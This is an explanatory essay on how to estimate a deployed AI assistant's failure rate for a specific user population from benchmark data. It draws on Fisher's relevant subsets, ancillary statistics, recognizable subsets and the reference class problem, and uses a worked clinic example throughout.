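# Estimating an AI model's failure rate for one user population: relevant subsets, reference classes and their limits

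## From a benchmark average to one population's failure rate

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions with a method for scoring an AI model's answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare models and to judge whether a model is safe enough to release. Some benchmarks measure ability, while others measure how often a model shows an undesirable behaviour that the evaluator defined in advance, such as giving dangerous medical advice. The *failure rate* is the share of conversations or tasks in a stated population in which that behaviour occurs.

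A model's failure rate must be defined for a particular population, because the model may fail at one rate with programmers who ask about Python and at a very different rate with parents who ask about a child's fever. Someone who deploys a model wants the rate for a *target population*, meaning the users and uses that the deployment will serve. An evaluator normally has *source data*, meaning graded cases from a benchmark or from the logs of an earlier service, many of which came from other people with other purposes. Estimating the target population's rate from source data is a problem of statistical inference much older than language models. Doctors face it when they quote a clinical trial's success rate to a patient unlike most of the trial's participants.

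### The benchmark's rate as a weighted average

In this invented example, an evaluator grades a chat assistant on 10,000 benchmark conversations and finds 200 failures, a rate of 2.0%. The evaluator also records whether each conversation concerns health and whether the user writes fluently or in a second language. These features sort the conversations into four *cells*, groups of cases that share the same values of the recorded features. A clinic wants to offer the assistant to migrant patients and expects their conversations to fall into the same four cells, but in very different proportions from the benchmark.

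| Cell | Benchmark conversations | Failures | Failure rate | Share of benchmark | Share of clinic's service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other topics, fluent writers | 7,000 | 70 | 1% | 70% | 10% |
| Other topics, second-language writers | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| Health, fluent writers | 1,900 | 95 | 5% | 19% | 20% |
| Health, second-language writers | 100 | 15 | 15% | 1% | 50% |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% | 100% | 100% |

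The overall rate in any population is the sum, over the cells, of each cell's share multiplied by its failure rate:

$$R = \sum_c w_c \, r_c$$

Here $r_c$ is the failure rate in cell $c$ and $w_c$ is the share of the population's conversations that fall in that cell. The shares add up to 1. For the benchmark the sum is 0.70 × 1% + 0.10 × 2% + 0.19 × 5% + 0.01 × 15%, which is 0.70% + 0.20% + 0.95% + 0.15%, or 2.0%. Health questions from second-language writers have the highest failure rate, 15%, but contribute the least to the total because they make up only 1% of the conversations. If the assistant failed in 30% of them instead, the overall rate would rise only to 2.15%.

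The rates $r_c$ describe the assistant, but the shares $w_c$ depend on how the benchmark's makers put it together. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their items, while 12.3% took all of theirs from datasets that happened to be readily accessible. Even with random sampling, the shares still depend on the makers, because they define the space of tasks to sample from. Reused material can also carry over peculiarities of its source. The paper gives the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from a no-calculator mathematics exam, for which the examiners picked numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good score on that benchmark would not predict performance on larger numbers, with which models struggle.

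The skew can be geographical. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) audited 11 text benchmarks and five image-text resources. It found that they centred on American linguistic conventions, and it found gaps between the documented data sources and the people the benchmarks were meant to serve. The paper gives prospective users a checklist for assessing whether a score applies to a given population, language or setting.

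Benchmark makers sometimes skew the mix of cases on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, includes a group of test conversations modelled on difficult examples from real use. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and it warns that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". This design is sensible for comparing an old model with a new one, because easy cases that both pass do little to distinguish them, but a clinic would be misusing the resulting error rate if it treated it as a forecast.

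The shares affect the total only if the assistant fails more often in some cells than in others. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that failure rates do differ, sometimes a great deal. The researchers put matched English and Hausa questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis to six models, and two fluent Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines. On a scale from 2 for a correct answer to −1 for an actively harmful one, five small models of the kind that run on local hardware averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. The raters initially flagged 5% of the small models' English answers and 38% of their Hausa answers as harmful; the Hausa figure fell to 25% after the researchers settled a disagreement about what harm meant. The paper argues that a safety claim established in English may be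 true but does not apply to such a setting.

The study has only 128 responses, and its breakdowns by model and question type often rest on one or two observations. The pooled gap is too large to be explained by the small sample. But the one frontier model in the study dropped only from 2.00 to 1.75, so the gap depends on the model as well as the language, and an evaluator cannot assume that a "Hausa penalty" measured on one system applies to another.

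User features can also combine to raise the failure rate. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) reports that the models it tested did worse for users with lower English proficiency and for users with less formal education, and worst for users with both. In the running example, too, the failure rate is highest where two features combine. Relative to fluent writers on other topics, writing in a second language adds one percentage point to the failure rate and asking about health adds four. If these effects added up, the model would fail on 6% of health questions from second-language writers. It fails on 15% of them in the benchmark, which an evaluator who looked at language and topic separately would not have expected.

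Published headline figures are averages of the same kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model gives an overall rate of harmless responses to harmful requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages. The rate was 94.67% through the interface for software developers, without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation), and 99.53% on the company's consumer site, with its system prompt. The corresponding failure rates are 5.33% and 0.47%, an elevenfold difference for one model, so a population has to include the setting as well as the people. The model's score without a system prompt was also almost two percentage points below that of Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic attributes most of the gap to one policy area, illegal substances. The 5.33% figure could therefore overstate the failure rate for a company whose product never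 involves drugs and understate it for a charity that counsels drug users.

### Sampling error

Even for the benchmark's own kind of conversation, 2.0% is an estimate. If the evaluator had collected a different 10,000 conversations from the same sources, they might have found 188 or 214 failures. *Sampling error* is the difference between an estimate and the true rate that comes only from which cases the evaluator happened to sample. *evalci* (2026), a paper about a software library for analysing evaluations, treats every evaluation result as a noisy estimate of an underlying population quantity. Its reanalysis of one public ranking found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0% of the benchmark papers they reviewed.

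The usual measure of sampling error is the *standard error*, which gives the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives it by supposing that the questions in a benchmark are random draws from a much larger, unseen "super-population" of questions. When every case scores either 0 or 1, and the $n$ cases are independent, an observed failure rate $p$ has the standard error

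$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p$ = 0.02 and $n$ = 10,000, the standard error is 0.0014, or 0.14 percentage points. A 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so here it runs from about 1.73% to 2.27%.

The 95% describes the procedure that produced the interval. If many evaluators each drew their own 10,000 conversations from the same super-population and computed an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. Statisticians call that proportion the procedure's *coverage*. Any single interval, such as 1.73% to 2.27%, either contains the true rate or does not, and the evaluator cannot tell which.

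Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of $n$, small cells give much less precise estimates than large ones. For fluent writers on other topics, with 7,000 conversations, the standard error is 0.12 percentage points. For health questions from second-language writers, which will make up half of the clinic's conversations, the sample has only 100 conversations and the standard error is 3.6 points. The 95% interval around that cell's 15% estimate runs from about 8% to 22%. It includes 10%, the rate we would expect if writing in a second language doubled the risk of failure and asking about health multiplied it by five, with no interaction between the two.

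The simple formula is also least reliable where cells are small. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages over many independent draws approximately follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) accepts the approximation for benchmarks with thousands of cases but shows that it usually produces error bars that are too narrow on small, specialised ones. The effect is small in the clinic's cell, where with 100 conversations and a true rate of 15%, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate about 93% of the time. The problem is worse when failures are rare. If the true rate in a cell of 100 conversations is 1%, about 37% of samples will contain no failures. For those samples, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval containing only 0%, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 63% of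 the time. The paper recommends several better intervals for small samples, both Bayesian and non-Bayesian.

The standard error of 3.6 points also assumes that the 100 health conversations with second-language writers are independent. Suppose they came from only 20 people, five each, and that each person's conversations either all fail or all succeed. The evaluator then has 20 independent observations, and the standard error is 8.0 points. That is the extreme case, but milder dependence is common in benchmarks, many of which include several questions about one passage or one question translated into several languages. When Miller recomputed standard errors to account for such groups, the corrected figure was three times the naive one on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and nearly twice the naive one on MGSM, which consists of the same school mathematics problems in many languages.

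### Which cases the 2% describes

A confidence interval applies to a particular population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for the choice of questions. But that wider universe still has the same mix of questions as the benchmark. In the example, the interval from 1.73% to 2.27% applies to a universe in which seven in ten conversations come from fluent writers who are not asking about health. The clinic's patients are a different population, and the interval does not show how much their failure rate differs from the rate in that universe.

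Failure rates estimated from real traffic also depend on which traffic is sampled. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed actual ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often OpenAI's models would misbehave. They describe their forecasts as "conditional on the sampled traffic distribution", and their main sample left out business customers and outside developers, among others.

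A migrant patient who asks the assistant about a rash belongs to several groups, each with its own failure rate. The rate is 2.0% among all benchmark conversations, 3.2% (35 in 1,100) among those with second-language writers, 5.5% (110 in 2,000) among those about health, and 15% among health conversations with second-language writers. Each figure is correct for its own group. The British statistician R. A. Fisher (1890–1962) held that inference about a case should rest on its "relevant subset", the part of the possible cases that resembles it. On that view, the evaluator has to decide what counts as resemblance before quoting any of the four rates.

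Deciding which cases should inform the estimate is a different task from working out how uncertain the estimate is, given the data obtained. More data of the same kind helps only with the uncertainty. If the evaluator enlarged the benchmark to a million conversations in the same proportions, the standard error of the 2.0% would fall to 0.014 percentage points, but the figure would still describe a population in which only one conversation in a hundred resembles those that make up half of the clinic's. At the benchmark's present size, using only that one in a hundred gives relevant cases but a wide interval, from 8% to 22%.

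Even after settling on those conversations, the evaluator has to choose which uncertainty to report. The benchmark happens to contain 100 of them, but another draw of 10,000 from the same sources could easily have contained 85 or 115. With the same 15% failure rate, the standard error would then have been 3.9 or 3.3 points. The evaluator could report the uncertainty for the 100 conversations in hand or an average over all the counts that might have turned up, a choice on which Fisher also had a firm view.

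## Fisher's relevant subsets and conditioning on ancillary statistics

Fisher held that the evaluator should report the uncertainty for the 100 conversations in hand, because the 85 or 115 that another draw might have produced have no bearing on how much can be learned about the failure rate from these 100. Such a calculation *conditions* on the observed count, meaning that it considers only possible samples that also contain 100 conversations of this kind. A *marginal* calculation averages over all possible samples, whatever their counts. The two can give very different answers from the same data, and statisticians after Fisher spent decades arguing about when to condition and on what.

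### Ancillary statistics

A *statistic* is any quantity computed from the data, such as an average or a count. Fisher noticed in the 1920s that some statistics carry no information about the unknown quantity by themselves, but do show how precisely one can estimate it from the rest of the data. He named them *ancillary statistics*. Lehmann and Scholz, in *Ancillarity*, define a statistic as ancillary if its probability distribution does not depend on the model's parameters, the unknown quantities that the analyst wants to estimate.

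*Ancillaries and Conditional Inference* (Fraser, 2004) discusses an example that B. L. Welch published in 1939. Two readings are taken of an unknown length, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere within half a unit of the true value. If the readings are 3.1 and 4.0, the true value must lie between 3.5 and 3.6, because no other value is within half a unit of both. If the readings are 3.5 and 3.6, the true value could lie anywhere between 3.1 and 4.0. The average reading is 3.55 in both cases, but the range of possible values is nine times as wide when the readings nearly agree. The gap between the readings is ancillary because a longer object shifts both readings equally, so the gap has the same distribution whatever the true length.

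Fisher's original purpose was to recover lost information. Statisticians now call his measure *Fisher information*. For $n$ independent graded conversations with failure rate $p$, it equals $n/[p(1-p)]$, which is 1 divided by the square of the standard error. When an analyst reduces a whole sample $X$ to a single estimate $\hat\theta$ of the parameter $\theta$, the estimate often carries less information than the sample did. Suppose, however, that the estimate and an ancillary statistic $V$ together capture everything in the data that bears on $\theta$. Fisher found that conditioning on $V$ then restores the loss:

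$$E\left[I_{\hat\theta \mid V}(\theta)\right] = I_X(\theta)$$

The left side is the information in the estimate given $V$, averaged over the possible values of $V$. The right side is the information in the whole sample. The equality holds only on average. For the observed value of $V$, the information in the estimate may be much higher or lower. Fisher concluded that inference should consider only the possible samples with the observed value of the ancillary statistic. Lane (2021), in *Optimal Relevant Subset Designs in Nonlinear Models*, calls this set of samples the relevant subset and notes that other authors call it the reference set. Battey's *Confidence sets of models and some inferential separations* (2025) describes an ancillary statistic as separating samples of the same size by their information content.

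Fisher came to this position gradually. *R. A. Fisher and the Fiducial Argument* (Zabell, 1992) shows that Fisher's first paper on interval estimation, in 1930, justified intervals by how often they would be right in repeated sampling, much as textbooks do now. Later in the 1930s, the statistician Maurice Bartlett pointed out that one of Fisher's tests did not have its stated error rate under repeated sampling. Fisher answered that an inference from two particular samples could not depend on "other samples which do not appear in the data".

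### Two instruments and a coin

Cox (1958), in *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference*, gave an influential example in favour of conditioning. A random device picks one of two measuring instruments with equal probability, and a scientist takes a single reading with it. Both instruments are right on average, but one is far less precise. The scientist knows which instrument the device picked. That choice is ancillary because its probabilities don't depend on the true value being measured.

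Cox's version used a hypothesis test, and Fraser recasts it with confidence intervals. The two instruments have standard deviations of 100 units and 1 unit. The scientist can use the ordinary 95% interval for whichever instrument the device picked, or look for an interval that is shorter on average and still has 95% coverage over both instruments together.

| Interval | With the imprecise instrument | With the precise instrument | Average length | Overall coverage |
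|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | ±196 (95% coverage) | ±1.96 (95% coverage) | 197.96 | 95% |
| Shorter on average | ±164 (90% coverage) | ±5 (almost 100% coverage) | 169 | 95% |

The interval that is shorter on average accepts more errors with the imprecise instrument, where avoiding them would add the most length, and makes up for them with needlessly wide intervals for the precise one. A scientist who has just used the imprecise instrument would report 95% confidence in an interval that misses one time in ten. They could justify this only by saying that they might have used the other instrument, and Cox thought that possibility irrelevant to interpreting a reading known to come from this one.

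The same problem arises if an evaluator tosses a coin to decide whether to grade 100 conversations or 10,000. With a true failure rate of 2%, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points for 100 conversations and 0.14 points for 10,000. The standard deviation of the estimate over both outcomes of the coin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.4^2 + 0.14^2}{2}} \approx 1.0$$

points. This figure is too small for the evaluator who graded 100 conversations and seven times too large for the one who graded 10,000. Suppose the evaluator used it anyway and reported the estimate plus or minus 1.95 points. With 100 conversations, the interval would contain the true 2% only if the sample held one, two or three failures, which happens about 73% of the time. An interval of ±2.74 points, from the standard error for 100 conversations, would contain it 95% of the time. With 10,000 conversations, the evaluator would report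 ±1.95 points when the data support about ±0.27.

The marginal figure depends on which quantity is averaged. Averaging the two standard errors gives 0.77 points, and averaging the Fisher information and converting back gives 0.20 points. All three figures are correct averages, but none describes an evaluation that anyone could have carried out. In real evaluations, the number of benchmark conversations that fall in a given cell varies by chance, much like the result of the coin toss.

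Cox drew from his example the general rule that the possible samples used in the calculation should resemble the observed one, as far as possible, in every respect that does not help to distinguish between values of $\theta$. This gives "resemblance" a definite but narrow meaning, which covers features such as the sample size or the instrument that affect the precision of an estimate of $\theta$. To apply the rule, the analyst must already have decided what $\theta$ is, which in the clinic's case means deciding whose failure rate to estimate.

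### Recognizable subsets

Fisher gave the last full account of his views in *Statistical Methods and Scientific Inference* (1956). According to Zabell, he held there that to assert a probability is to specify a reference set, place the case at hand in it, and assert that nobody can recognize a subset that contains the case and has a different probability. By this standard, 2.0% is not the probability that the assistant will fail a second-language writer who asks about a rash, because anyone who knows the topic and the user's language can place the conversation in a subset where the observed failure rate is 15%.

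Buehler (1959), in *Some Validity Criteria for Statistical Inferences*, turned the idea into a criterion for judging confidence intervals. Suppose a method produces an interval $C(X)$ from data $X$ and has a stated coverage of $\gamma$, such as 95%. A set $A$ of possible data is a *recognizable subset* for that method if there is some fixed margin $\varepsilon > 0$ such that either

$$P_\theta\big(\theta \in C(X) \mid X \in A\big) \geq \gamma + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

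or

$$P_\theta\big(\theta \in C(X) \mid X \in A\big) \leq \gamma - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

When the data fall in $A$, the interval contains the parameter's true value more often than stated, or less often than stated, by at least a fixed margin, whatever that value is. Buehler and later authors call $A$ a relevant subset, which is easily confused with Fisher's use of the term for the samples to which inference should be restricted.

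Requiring the inequality to hold for every $\theta$ excludes differences in coverage that nobody could exploit. Most subsets raise coverage for some values of $\theta$ and lower it for others, and an observer who does not know $\theta$ cannot tell which applies. A statistician who states 95% confidence should be willing to bet at those odds, either for or against the interval containing the true value. An opponent sees the same data and decides when to bet. If a recognizable subset exists, the opponent can profit in the long run, without knowing $\theta$, by betting only when the data fall in that subset.

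*Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets* (Pawitan, Lee and Lee, 2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two independent observations are each equally likely to be $\theta - 1$, $\theta$ or $\theta + 1$, where $\theta$ is an unknown whole number. The interval for $\theta$ runs from the smaller observation to the larger. Seven of the nine equally likely pairs give an interval that contains $\theta$, so the coverage is 7/9, or 78%. But the interval is certain to contain $\theta$ if the observations differ, and contains it only a third of the time if they are equal. For example, if the observations are 3 and 5, $\theta$ must be 4.

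An opponent can therefore wait for equal observations and bet against the interval. At the odds implied by 78% confidence, a ticket that pays $1 if the interval misses costs 2/9 of a dollar, or about 22 cents. When the observations are equal, the interval misses two times in three, so the ticket is worth about 67 cents. The opponent gains about 44 cents per bet on average, whatever $\theta$ is. Quoting 78% is a mistake because the gap between the observations shows whether the right figure is 33% or 100%. The gap is ancillary, and a statistician who conditions on it quotes the right figure in each case and loses no money on average.

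Casella, in *Conditional Inference from Confidence Sets*, sets out a more general version in which the opponent can also vary the stake. Let $k(X)$ be the stake, between −1 and 1, with negative values for bets against the interval. Let $\mathbf{1}$ equal 1 if the interval contains $\theta$ and 0 if it does not. The opponent has a winning strategy if

$$E_\theta\big[(\mathbf{1} - \gamma)\,k(X)\big] > \varepsilon\, E_\theta\,|k(X)| \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

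The left side is the opponent's average gain, and the right side is a fixed fraction of the average amount at stake. Such an opponent would beat the scientist who used Cox's instruments with the interval that is shorter on average, just by betting against that interval whenever the device picks the imprecise instrument.

### The counterexample to Fisher's claim

Fisher believed that an analyst could rule out recognizable subsets by using statistics that captured all the information in the sample, provided the analyst had no prior knowledge of the parameters. His example was the *t interval*, the standard interval for the mean of a bell-shaped population whose spread is also unknown. It uses only the sample mean $\bar{x}$ and the sample standard deviation $s$, which together contain all the sample's information about the population. Fisher wrote that there was therefore "no possibility of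 recognizing any sub-set of cases" with a different probability. Zabell found that the statistician George Barnard, who read a draft in 1955, had asked Fisher to justify this step. Fisher replied that it could "scarcely be disputed" but gave no proof.

Robert Buehler and A. P. Feddersen disproved the claim in 1963. They used the smallest possible sample, two observations, and a 50% t interval, which runs from the smaller observation to the larger and contains the population mean exactly half the time. They then looked only at samples in which the sample mean $\bar{x}$ was close to zero relative to the sample standard deviation $s$, with $|\bar{x}|/s$ below a certain cut-off. *The Conditional Level of Student's t Test* (Brown, 1967) reports that they showed the interval's coverage in those samples to be above 51.8% for every possible population mean and standard deviation.

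Brown proved that subsets like the one that gave a gain of 1.8 points exist for t intervals at every confidence level and every sample size from two upwards. He also found a much larger discrepancy with two observations and a better cut-off, where the 50% interval contains the true mean at least two-thirds of the time in the subset. Roughly, the cut-off removes many of the samples in which the two observations lie close together. Those samples give short intervals, which miss the true mean more often.

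Zabell considers the 1963 result a decisive refutation of Fisher's clearest attempt to justify his theory of inference. The result undermined Fisher's claim that using all the information in the sample guarantees the absence of recognizable subsets, but not his advice to condition on ancillary statistics. Nor did it make the t interval unsafe. In *Properties of Students t*, Robinson later proved that no recognizable subset exists on which the t interval's coverage is too low by a fixed margin for every parameter value. An opponent can profit by betting on the interval but has no guaranteed way to profit by betting against it, so the stated confidence is conservative.

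Pawitan and colleagues established when an analyst can be sure that no recognizable subset remains. Their theorem concerns intervals that use the full *likelihood*, which is the probability of the observed data regarded as a function of $\theta$. They multiply the likelihood by a suitable weighting function and rescale the result so that the area under the curve is 1. The confidence in any interval is the area above it. They proved that confidence calculated in this way leaves no recognizable subset, under some regularity conditions, and drew two practical consequences:

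- If a single statistic captures all the information about $\theta$, the ordinary confidence interval from that statistic has correct coverage and leaves no recognizable subset.
- If no such statistic exists, the analyst can condition on a *maximal ancillary*, an ancillary statistic that nobody can make more detailed without its ceasing to be ancillary. The resulting interval has correct conditional coverage and leaves no further recognizable subset.

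In the whole-number example, the gap between the observations is a maximal ancillary. Once the statistician quotes 33% or 100% depending on the gap, no other feature of the data helps the opponent.

The theorem covers problems with one unknown parameter, so it does not justify Fisher's claim about the t interval, where the spread is also unknown. Its exact form also requires continuous measurements, but an evaluation produces a whole number of failures. For failure rates, the stated confidence and the coverage therefore agree only approximately, though the agreement improves as the sample grows. The theorem also takes the statistical model as given. Pawitan and colleagues protect the statistician against opponents who have the same data and model, but an opponent who knows something else about the case could still win.

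### Objections and replies

Jerzy Neyman, who developed the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s, judged a procedure by its long-run performance. On this view, the scientist with two instruments should choose, among the procedures with 95% coverage, the one that gives shorter intervals on average. Welch used an argument of this kind against conditioning in 1939. Cox accepted a marginal rule for someone who wants a rule with specified long-run properties, although he doubted that the properties specified in this case were sensible. He rejected it for anyone who wants to know what the data in hand show.

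Fraser replies by examining what optimizing the average produces. In Welch's example of two readings, the 75% interval with the shortest average length is empty a quarter of the time and covers the entire range of possible values the rest of the time. It is empty when the readings lie within about 0.13 of each other, because the range of possible values is then wide and covering it would require a long interval. Fraser also imagines a consultant who advertises shorter 95% intervals than any competitor, and achieves this by giving clients with good instruments intervals that are too wide and clients with poor instruments intervals that are too narrow.

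Basu showed that correct coverage guarantees little by itself, and Casella recounts an example that applies directly to failure rates. An evaluator who has not graded a single conversation draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.05, the evaluator reports that the failure rate is under 50%. If it is above 0.95, the evaluator reports that the rate is 50% or more. Otherwise, the evaluator reports that the rate is between 0% and 100%. This procedure is right exactly 95% of the time, whatever the true rate.

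An evaluator can also condition without giving up Neyman's guarantee, because an interval that has 95% coverage with each instrument has 95% coverage over both. Conditioning makes the intervals longer on average, from 169 to 197.96 units in Fraser's version. That seems a small drawback for anyone who will act on one particular evaluation, as the clinic will.

Non-unique ancillaries are a more serious problem. Basu proved in 1959 that maximal ancillaries exist, but noted that a problem may have more than one. Evans and Frangakis (2022), in *On Resolving Problems with Conditionality and Its Implications for Characterizing Statistical Evidence*, give a numerical example that fits a question about conversations. Suppose an evaluator knows that a third of a service's conversations concern health and that half come from second-language writers. The evaluator does not know how the two features combine,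 and considers two hypotheses:

| Kind of conversation | Share if topic and language are unrelated | Share if they are related |
|---|---|---|
| Health, second-language writer | 2/12 | 1/12 |
| Health, fluent writer | 2/12 | 3/12 |
| Other topic, second-language writer | 4/12 | 5/12 |
| Other topic, fluent writer | 4/12 | 3/12 |

The evaluator reads one conversation at random and picks the hypothesis under which it is more probable. The conversation is a health question from a second-language writer, so the evaluator concludes that topic and language are unrelated. If they really are unrelated, this rule gives the right answer for half of the conversations about health, but for only a third of the conversations with second-language writers. Topic is ancillary because a third of conversations concern health under both hypotheses, and language is ancillary because the share of second-language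 writers is also the same under both. Conditioning on both would leave only the conversation that the evaluator read, with no variation from which to calculate an error rate.

Statisticians have proposed different ways to handle the choice between ancillary statistics. Lehmann and Scholz report that Cox suggested in 1971 that the analyst should prefer the one that best separates informative samples from uninformative ones. Pawitan and colleagues accept that different maximal ancillaries can lead to different confidence levels, but point out that each choice leaves no further recognizable subset, so the analyst still avoids a sure loss.

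Evans and Frangakis would disqualify both candidates in the example. If two-thirds of the conversations concerned health rather than one-third, second-language writers would account for half of all conversations under one hypothesis and three-eighths under the other, so the writer's language would carry information about which hypothesis is true. Evans and Frangakis argue that a statistic is not truly ancillary if whether it is ancillary depends on the distribution of another ancillary. They would condition only on ancillaries that pass this test. Only a trivial one passes here, so the evaluator would not condition at all. This proposal resolves the ambiguity, but in many problems it rules out most of the conditioning that Fisher wanted.

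In 1990 Lawrence Brown, who had extended the t-interval result, described what he called an ancillarity paradox in regression. An analyst predicts an outcome from several variables and also estimates a constant, the expected outcome when all those variables are zero. If the values of the variables are fixed, any estimator of the constant that does better than the usual one for some parameter values does worse for others. But if two or more variables take random values from a known normal distribution, another estimator has a smaller average squared error for every parameter value. The values of the variables are ancillary, so on Fisher's view their distribution should not affect the analysis, yet it determines whether the usual estimator can be improved on.

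For any particular set of values, the rival estimator still does worse than the usual one for some parameter values. Its advantage appears only after averaging over sets that the analyst did not obtain. Someone who fits thousands of such regressions and cares about the total error still has a good reason to use it. Brown's result is therefore a reason to consider the distribution of an ancillary when choosing an estimator, but it gives an evaluator who graded 100 conversations no reason to report a standard error averaged over evaluations of 100 and 10,000.

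Conditioning can also go too far. Lehmann and Scholz note that it conflicts with deliberate randomization. When an evaluator picks conversations at random from a log, the list of those picked is ancillary, because the selection probabilities do not depend on the failure rate. Strict conditioning would treat that list as fixed and so discard the random variation that justifies the standard error. In a passage Battey quotes, Ole Barndorff-Nielsen and Cox advise calculating a person's risk of heart disease conditional on features such as age and smoking, but warn that without some limit each individual would become unique and so "uninformative about other individuals". The definition of an ancillary statistic does not set that limit, so the evaluator has to judge where to stop.

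Casella raises a related problem with Buehler's criterion. Finding a recognizable subset shows that a method's coverage differs from the stated figure on some set of possible data, but it may not be sensible to restrict an inference to that set. Buehler and Feddersen's subset, for example, contains samples whose mean is close to zero relative to their spread, but zero has no special status in the problem. The same argument works with 10 or 1,000 in place of zero, and one sample may belong to some of the resulting subsets and not to others. An analyst would have no reason to base the reported confidence on one of these subsets rather than another.

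Casella contrasts this with the subset Fisher used to criticise Welch's test, which compares the means of two populations whose variances are unknown and possibly unequal. Among samples whose observed variances were equal, the test rejected a true hypothesis more often than its stated error rate. Fisher regarded those samples as a natural reference set, and Casella credits him with an intuition for choosing subsets that were also meaningful. But neither Fisher nor anyone since has found a general method for making that choice. An evaluator who finds a subset with an unusual error rate still has to explain why it is the right comparison for the case at hand.

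### Conditioning on a benchmark's data

Such a reason is easy to give for the clinic, because half of its conversations will be health questions from second-language writers, and both features plausibly affect how well the assistant answers. Conditioning on both shows that the benchmark's average is misleading for these patients. Suppose the evaluator treats the 2.0% average as the probability of failure in every benchmark conversation, and sells tickets for 2 cents that pay $1 if the assistant fails. An opponent would break even by buying a ticket for each of the 10,000 conversations, but could profit by instead buying tickets only for health questions from second-language writers, because those tickets are worth 15 cents each on average.

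This bet differs from Buehler's in two ways. First, his criterion applies to the coverage of an interval, and the evaluator's interval of 1.73% to 2.27% remains valid for the average over the benchmark's mix of conversations. The mistake is to apply that average to a group that anyone can recognize as different. Second, a statistician can derive the coverage on a subset such as Buehler and Feddersen's before collecting data, whereas the evaluator has to estimate the 15% failure rate from 100 conversations. The 95% interval of 8% to 22% leaves little doubt here that the rate exceeds 2%, but an evaluator who searched hundreds of small groups would find some with high observed failure rates by chance alone.

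Conditioning also settles which standard error to report with the 15%, namely the 3.6 points for the 100 conversations in hand. But neither number describes the clinic's patients, because Cox defined statistical inference as leading from observations to "conclusions about the populations sampled", and nobody has sampled those patients. To apply the 15% to them, the evaluator must assume that the failure rate within each cell is the same in the source data and in the target population, which is called a *transport assumption*.

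The assumption could easily be false. The benchmark's second-language writers might be university students asking about colds and sports injuries, while the clinic's patients ask about pregnancy and diabetes medication. If the assistant fails in 15% of conversations with the students and 25% of those with the patients, the forecast for this cell would be ten percentage points too low even if every calculation within the benchmark were correct.

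## Choosing the reference class and the user features to match on

The clinic's patients differ from the benchmark's users in more than topic and language, and an evaluator who groups conversations by other features will report different failure rates. A *reference class* is the set of cases whose observed frequency someone uses as the probability for a particular case or group. The *reference class problem* is that every case belongs to many such sets with different frequencies, and the frequencies alone do not determine which set to use.

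### One patient, many classes

For the patient who asks about a rash in her second language, the evaluator could already quote a failure rate of 2% (all conversations), 5.5% (health questions) or 15% (health questions from second-language writers). She is also over 60, left school at 14 and types on a phone. The benchmark recorded none of this, but each fact puts her in another class with its own failure rate. The English logician John Venn described this difficulty in 1866. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) quotes him as writing that every individual thing has "an indefinite number of properties or attributes" and so might belong to an indefinite number of classes.

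Stern, a physician, shows how much the choice of reference class can matter in medicine. He reports a comparison of two statistical models that estimate an intensive-care patient's risk of death. The models use 12 and 13 risk factors and share only three, so the same patient falls into a different reference class under each model. Across 11,320 patients, the models were about equally accurate, and their predictions differed by one percentage point on average. But the two predictions were more than 20 points apart for 19.8% of the patients and 10 to 20 points apart for another 19.1%.

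Even with more data on accuracy, we could not always tell which model to prefer. Stern imagines six patients, three of whom will have an event such as a heart attack. A model puts two of those three in a high-risk group with one of the other three, and puts the remaining patients in a low-risk group. It gives the groups risks of two-thirds and one-third, which exactly match the share of each group that will have the event. There are nine ways to divide the patients like this, all equally accurate, and each patient is at high risk under some of them and at low risk under the rest.

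### Rules for picking one class

Hans Reichenbach, who gave the problem its name, proposed using the narrowest class "for which suitable statistics can be compiled". For the patient with the rash, this rule gives the 15% failure rate if 100 conversations count as suitable statistics, but Reichenbach set no threshold for that. If four of the 100 conversations were about rashes and one of those failed, the evaluator would have to decide whether 25% from four cases is a better estimate than 15% from 100.

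The rule can also select absurd classes, as Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996) point out in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*. In a clinic version of their example, the class consists of the 85 health conversations with second-language writers in which the assistant did not fail, plus the patient's own conversation. This class contains her conversation, is narrower than the class of all such conversations, and has excellent statistics, with no failures in 85 graded cases, so the rule puts her risk at 0%. The philosophers Henry Kyburg and John Pollock tried to exclude classes defined by joining groups with an "or". Bacchus and colleagues reply that some useful statistics have exactly that form, such as a figure for the inherited disease Tay-Sachs that covers two separate populations jointly. An evaluator can avoid the problem more simply by defining classes only with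 features that are known before the assistant answers.

Wesley Salmon replaced narrowness with *homogeneity*. A class $A$ is homogeneous for failure $F$ if no further feature $C$ divides it into parts with different failure rates:

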